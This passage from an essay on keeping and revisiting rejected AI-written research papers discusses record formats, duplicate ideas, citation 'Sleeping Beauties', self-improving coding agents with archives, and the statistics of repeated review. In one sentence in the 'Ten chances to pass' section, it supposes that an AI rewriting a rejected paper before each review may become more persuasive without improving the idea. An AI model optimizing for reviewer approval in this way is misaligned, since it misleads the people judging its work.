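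### What an entry should contain

Some builders of AI research agents already record abandoned work, mostly so that people can check what an agent did. *XScientist* (2026) sets out a record format for long automated research projects that keeps discarded branches, because later reviewers often need these most. Someone who sees only the final successful experiment can't tell whether the agent dropped a failed comparison. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a similar record, in which each dead end has a hypothesis, an account of how it failed, a lesson, a date and a note of who suggested it. One sample entry records an AI's suggestion that trimming routine code would bring a test score back up to about 80%, but the score stayed at 57.5%.

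A measurement settled that question, but the reader of paper 412 had only an opinion. An archive of conceptual work therefore needs to record more about each verdict and who gave it. An entry for paper 412 might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | The full paper |
| Prompt | The request that produced it |
| Model version | Which model, and how much approval training it had had |
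| Reader | Engineer, no background in group responsibility, 20 minutes |
| Reason for rejection | "Changes the subject" |
| Reader's confidence | 75% |
| What would change the verdict | A good reason to treat many copies as one speaker |

Staff should keep the full text of a rejected paper, because a reader who missed its point will leave that point out of a summary. They should also record the reader's confidence as a number, so they can find the doubtful rejections later, which they couldn't do from a form with only accept and reject boxes. A second reader should form a view before seeing the first reader's remark, or they may repeat it.

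An archive also needs to separate ideas that failed from ideas that nobody finished. *Atlas* (2026), a tool for inspecting an agent's work, shows why the agent closed each ruled-out path and leaves deferred paths open. The agents in *AReaL-TIK* (2026), which optimize low-level code, can archive a working program and reactivate it when new evidence justifies more work. They abandon a program only after repeated attempts fail verification, or when evidence shows the direction is wrong. A laboratory that applied this rule to papers on honesty would abandon almost none, since evidence seldom refutes them. It would need a weaker ground for closing a paper permanently, such as a contradiction that the AI has tried and failed to remove.

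### Reading each idea once

AI systems repeat themselves a lot. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system wrote 4,000 research ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were unique. If the laboratory's 10,000 papers repeat at the same rate, they contain about 500 ideas. Spending an hour on one paper for each idea would take twelve or thirteen weeks, while spending an hour on every paper would take about five years.

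Sorting papers into groups can go wrong. Software that compares wording might file paper 412 with fifty papers on group responsibility, and a reader who sees only one typical paper from that group would never reach it. The novelty checks that misclassified new ideas as old ones failed in much the same way. Reading the least typical paper in each group as well as a typical one would catch some of these cases but double the work.

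### What should prompt another look

The best reason to reopen a rejected idea is a new result that supplies what the first reader found missing. If each entry states what would change the decision, an AI can easily check new publications against those conditions every week. It is also worth reopening entries when a stronger model becomes available, because that model can reread the whole archive.

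A third reason to revisit a rejected idea is that it turns up again independently. Suppose a sound idea has a 20% chance of appearing in a batch from another developer's model, and an unsound one has a 5% chance. If the idea appears, the chance that it is sound rises from 1% to about 4%, which could justify an hour of reading. A repeat from the same model is much weaker evidence, because models often repeat themselves.

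*GoalEvolve* (2026), in which AI agents evolve algorithms, treats repeats in the opposite way. It stores every proposed idea with a label, and negative results suppress later proposals of the same kind. This is sensible when the negative result came from a test. If the laboratory did the same with its readers' opinions, one mistaken remark about paper 412 would keep anyone from seeing the idea again.

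Some sound ideas will meet none of these conditions, so staff also need a set date for reviewing rejected ideas. The history of science suggests roughly how far off that date might have to be.

### How long recognition can take

Researchers who study citations call a paper a Sleeping Beauty if it gets few citations for years and then suddenly gets many. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) measured this delay for 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citation count in the year of publication to its count in its peak year. For every year up to the peak, they subtracted the actual count from the line's value, then divided by the actual count (or by 1 if it was zero). The paper's score is the sum of these figures.

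A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next year scores 90. If it had instead received two citations a year from the second year through the tenth, before the same 20, it would score 36. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 article on how solids adsorb substances from solutions. Scores run continuously from very low to very high, so no natural cutoff separates late-recognized papers from ordinary ones.

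For the fifteen highest scorers, citations took off 46 to 101 years after publication, with a median delay of 67 years. These cases are extreme because the score rewards long delays, and no laboratory could plan around them. The fifteen papers appeared between 1901 and 1958, but 13 of them took off between 1994 and 2007. Part of this clustering probably comes from the growth of scientific publishing, which tends to make a paper's citations peak later. Still, it looks more as if science changed around these papers than as if each had its own waiting time, which is a reason to revisit rejected ideas in response to events more than on set dates.

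The events often happened in another field. Among the 1,000 highest scorers, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. A 1977 paper by Zachary on conflict in small groups went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, then suddenly became important when the network scientists Girvan and Newman used the social network it described to test a method for finding communities. A laboratory that always returns its rejected ideas to the same engineers would miss this kind of rediscovery.

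But neglect is different from rejection. The fifteen include the 1935 paper on whether quantum mechanics is complete by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who had little trouble getting a hearing. Ke and colleagues take this as a sign that a premature topic can fail to attract attention whoever introduces it. They also excluded papers with no citations, nearly 13 million of the 35 million in the database. Any good idea that the field permanently overlooked is probably in one of those.

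*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years will become Sleeping Beauties. At the same rate, an archive of 10,000 papers would hold about ten, though peer-reviewed medical articles are a poor guide to what an AI writes on request.

*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarizes earlier research which found that the chance of recognition after years of near-total neglect also falls quickly over time. If the chance in any year is inversely proportional to the time since publication, an idea is equally likely to become recognizable between years 1 and 2, between years 2 and 4, and between years 4 and 8. A laboratory could therefore look again after one, two, four and eight years, and each look would be about equally useful. If the chance falls faster than this, the later looks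 are less useful. AI research may also move so quickly that the intervals should be months, but citation records from the last century can't show whether they should be.

### When programs keep their weaker versions

The closest experiments on keeping unpromising work come from software that improves itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and write code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a version of the agent to modify its own code, and a benchmark scored the new version. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout.

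Every version that could still edit code went into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system picked which version to modify by weighted random choice. A version's weight was 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))), which rises with its score, multiplied by 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of working versions made from it. A version that scores 50% and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12 and is more than twice as likely to be picked.

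The team compared this method with two others that abandon weak versions sooner. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software, and Polyglot tests programming in several languages.

| What the system builds on | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, for comparison | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| The latest working version only, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
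| Any archived version, with weights | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The system without an archive hardly improved, because one bad change held back every version after it. But most of the difference between that system and the full method comes from being able to return to the best version, which any sensible laboratory would do anyway. Keeping weaker versions as well added about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, as the last two rows show. The Polyglot gain amounts to four tasks out of 50. The team repeated the full method three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the comparison seems to rest on a single run of the system that always returns to the best version.

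The full method's path to its best agent on SWE-bench does show how a weak version can help. The new versions at rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents, but the system later built better agents on them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to theirs. For paper 412, that would mean judging the proposal partly by its follow-up papers, which the laboratory has to commission first.

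Related systems preserve variety more deliberately. *CodeEvolve* (2025) searches for programs that solve mathematical problems. One of its methods groups solutions by their features and keeps the best in each group, so an unusual solution competes only with others like it. The system needed this method to beat the results of AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind, and did worse when it kept only the top scorers overall. A laboratory could likewise keep the best paper from each group of similar papers.

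An archive also helped in a follow-up study on tasks other than coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran each version of their system five times in *Hyperagents*. The median score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without. The median for predicting which AI papers conferences had accepted was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without. The starting agent scored zero on that task only because it answered in the wrong format, and most of the runs without an archive apparently never fixed this, so the 0.0 exaggerates the difference.

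In all these systems, a benchmark scored every version, so returning to a weak one soon showed whether it led to better ones. The laboratory has no such score for papers on honesty. The Darwin Gödel Machine also permanently discarded any version that could no longer edit code, so its archive held mediocre versions but no complete failures. Staff who have only their opinion of a paper can't easily tell a mediocre one from a complete failure.

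### Estimating how much was missed

Before spending months on an archive, a laboratory would want to know roughly how many advances it contains, which it can estimate by auditing a sample. Suppose staff draw 300 of the 10,000 rejected papers at random, spend a day on each (60 weeks of work for one person), and find no advances.

If a fraction p of the archive were advances, the chance of drawing none in 300 ideas would be about (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So if the staff find no advances after more than a year of work, they can say with 95% confidence only that the archive holds at most about 100.

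This assumes that the auditors recognize every advance they read. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles. The table also includes a case in which they recognize only 7%, the share of excellent unfamiliar papers that the careful reader kept.

| Papers examined, none judged an advance | Bound if auditors recognize all advances | If they recognize half | If they recognize 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
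| 300 | 98 | 198 | 1,425 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 58 | 427 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 18 | 141 |

If the auditors recognize none of the sound ideas among the rejected papers, the audit puts no upper limit on how many there are. Auditors who lack the concept that paper 412 depends on will reject it again even after spending a full day on it, and the laboratory will count that as a correct rejection.

The staff can estimate the recognition rate by slipping ideas they know to be sound into the sample. Ideas that were later realized are an obvious source, but most were fairly easy for the field to accept, so the estimate would probably be too high. The staff also need to check what the auditors find. If auditors wrongly credit one ordinary paper in 100, they will report about three advances in 300 papers even when there are none.

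Auditors can also learn more from the same effort by using the readers' confidence figures. Suppose readers marked 1,000 of the rejections as doubtful. The auditors could examine 150 of those and 150 of the other 9,000. If they find no advances in either group, the bound on missed advances is about 18 for the doubtful papers and about 180 for the rest. The laboratory would then know much more about the group where it expects most of its mistakes, but less about the other.

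### Ten chances to pass

Each new review gives an unsound paper another chance to be accepted. If such a paper has a 2% chance of passing one review, it has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of passing at least one of ten independent reviews. In an archive with 9,900 unsound papers, about 1,800 would pass at least one of the ten reviews, compared with about 200 if each were reviewed once.

Duplicates cause the same problem even when nobody decides to review an idea again. If an AI writes up an unsound idea twenty times and a different person reads each copy, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them accepts it. Any limit on reviews therefore has to apply to each idea, not each document. It should also count reviews of rewritten papers, since an AI that rewrites a rejected paper before each review is getting better at persuading readers, perhaps without improving the idea.

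The laboratory can correct for repeated reviews in several ways, but some of these lose most of the benefit. The sound paper in this table is the excellent, unfamiliar one that a careful reader keeps 7% of the time. The calculation assumes that readers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Unsound paper passes | Sound paper passes |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 2% | 7% |
| Ten reviews, one approval enough | 18% | 52% |
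| Ten reviews, one approval enough, stricter bar | 2% | 10% |
| Ten reviews, two approvals needed | 1.6% | 15% |
| Average of ten reviews, bar set so that 2% of unsound papers pass | 2% | 41% |

Under the stricter bar, each reader approves only 0.2% of unsound papers. This keeps the overall error at 2%, but nine extra reviews raise the sound paper's chance of approval only from 7% to 10%. Averaging the readers' scores works far better because it uses every reader's impression, including those of readers who were nearly convinced. The archive should therefore store a score from every reading, along with the verdict.

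Staff rarely know how many times they will reopen a paper, so they can't always set the bar for ten reviews. They can instead cap the total chance of accepting an unsound paper at 2% and divide it among the reviews, allowing 1% at the first, 0.5% at the second, 0.25% at the third and so on. The total stays within 2% even if readers' errors are related. By the fifth review, only one unsound paper in 1,600 would pass, so only strong new evidence is likely to get a paper through.

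The total can be higher if a paper that passes review gets only two more weeks of work. Even then, 1,800 unsound papers would take about 70 years of one person's time.

If readers share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, repeated reviews do less harm and less good. In the extreme case, ten such readers would all give the same verdict, and the reviews after the first would not change the outcome for either paper.

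### Who would do the reading

No prominent laboratory, journal or repository is known for keeping rejected AI work to reread later, though a laboratory could be doing so without announcing it. Much current software replaces rejected ideas instead of revisiting them, as does one system that Liu and colleagues tested. Outsiders can't easily revisit the ideas either. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run.

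Even a well-run archive can't recover papers that the AI never wrote. If approval training makes unfamiliar papers rarer with each round, the oldest batches are the most worth searching. A laboratory should also keep a copy of the model from before that training. Staff could then give the old model new prompts, which would be more useful than rereading the few unfamiliar papers that the newer model produced.

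A stronger model trained on past verdicts may reject paper 412 for the same reason the engineer did, and only explain the rejection more fluently. The paper-review task in *Hyperagents* shows how easily this could happen, since it rewarded agents for matching past conference decisions. Before asking a new model to search the archive, the staff could test it on planted ideas that earlier readers wrongly rejected. If it rejects them too, its agreement with the old verdicts is weak evidence that they were right.

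Revisiting rejected ideas also has to be worth the time it takes. Suppose that reading each of the 500 ideas for an hour takes twelve and a half weeks, that readers pass 7% of the sound ideas and 2% of the others, and that two weeks of follow-up work settles each idea that passes. Follow-up on about ten unsound ideas adds 20 weeks. If a sound idea is worth 200 weeks of research, as in the earlier example, the search is worth the time when at least one idea in about 215 is sound. At the one-in-a-thousand rate for neglected medical papers, it would take more time than it was worth.

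Those odds reflect the laboratory's interest, which may be quite different from an individual reader's. Most people who spent three months on the archive would find nothing, and the few who succeeded would have shown that a colleague had made a mistake. Staff with new papers waiting will probably put off the work unless the laboratory sets aside hours for it and judges them by how carefully they search.
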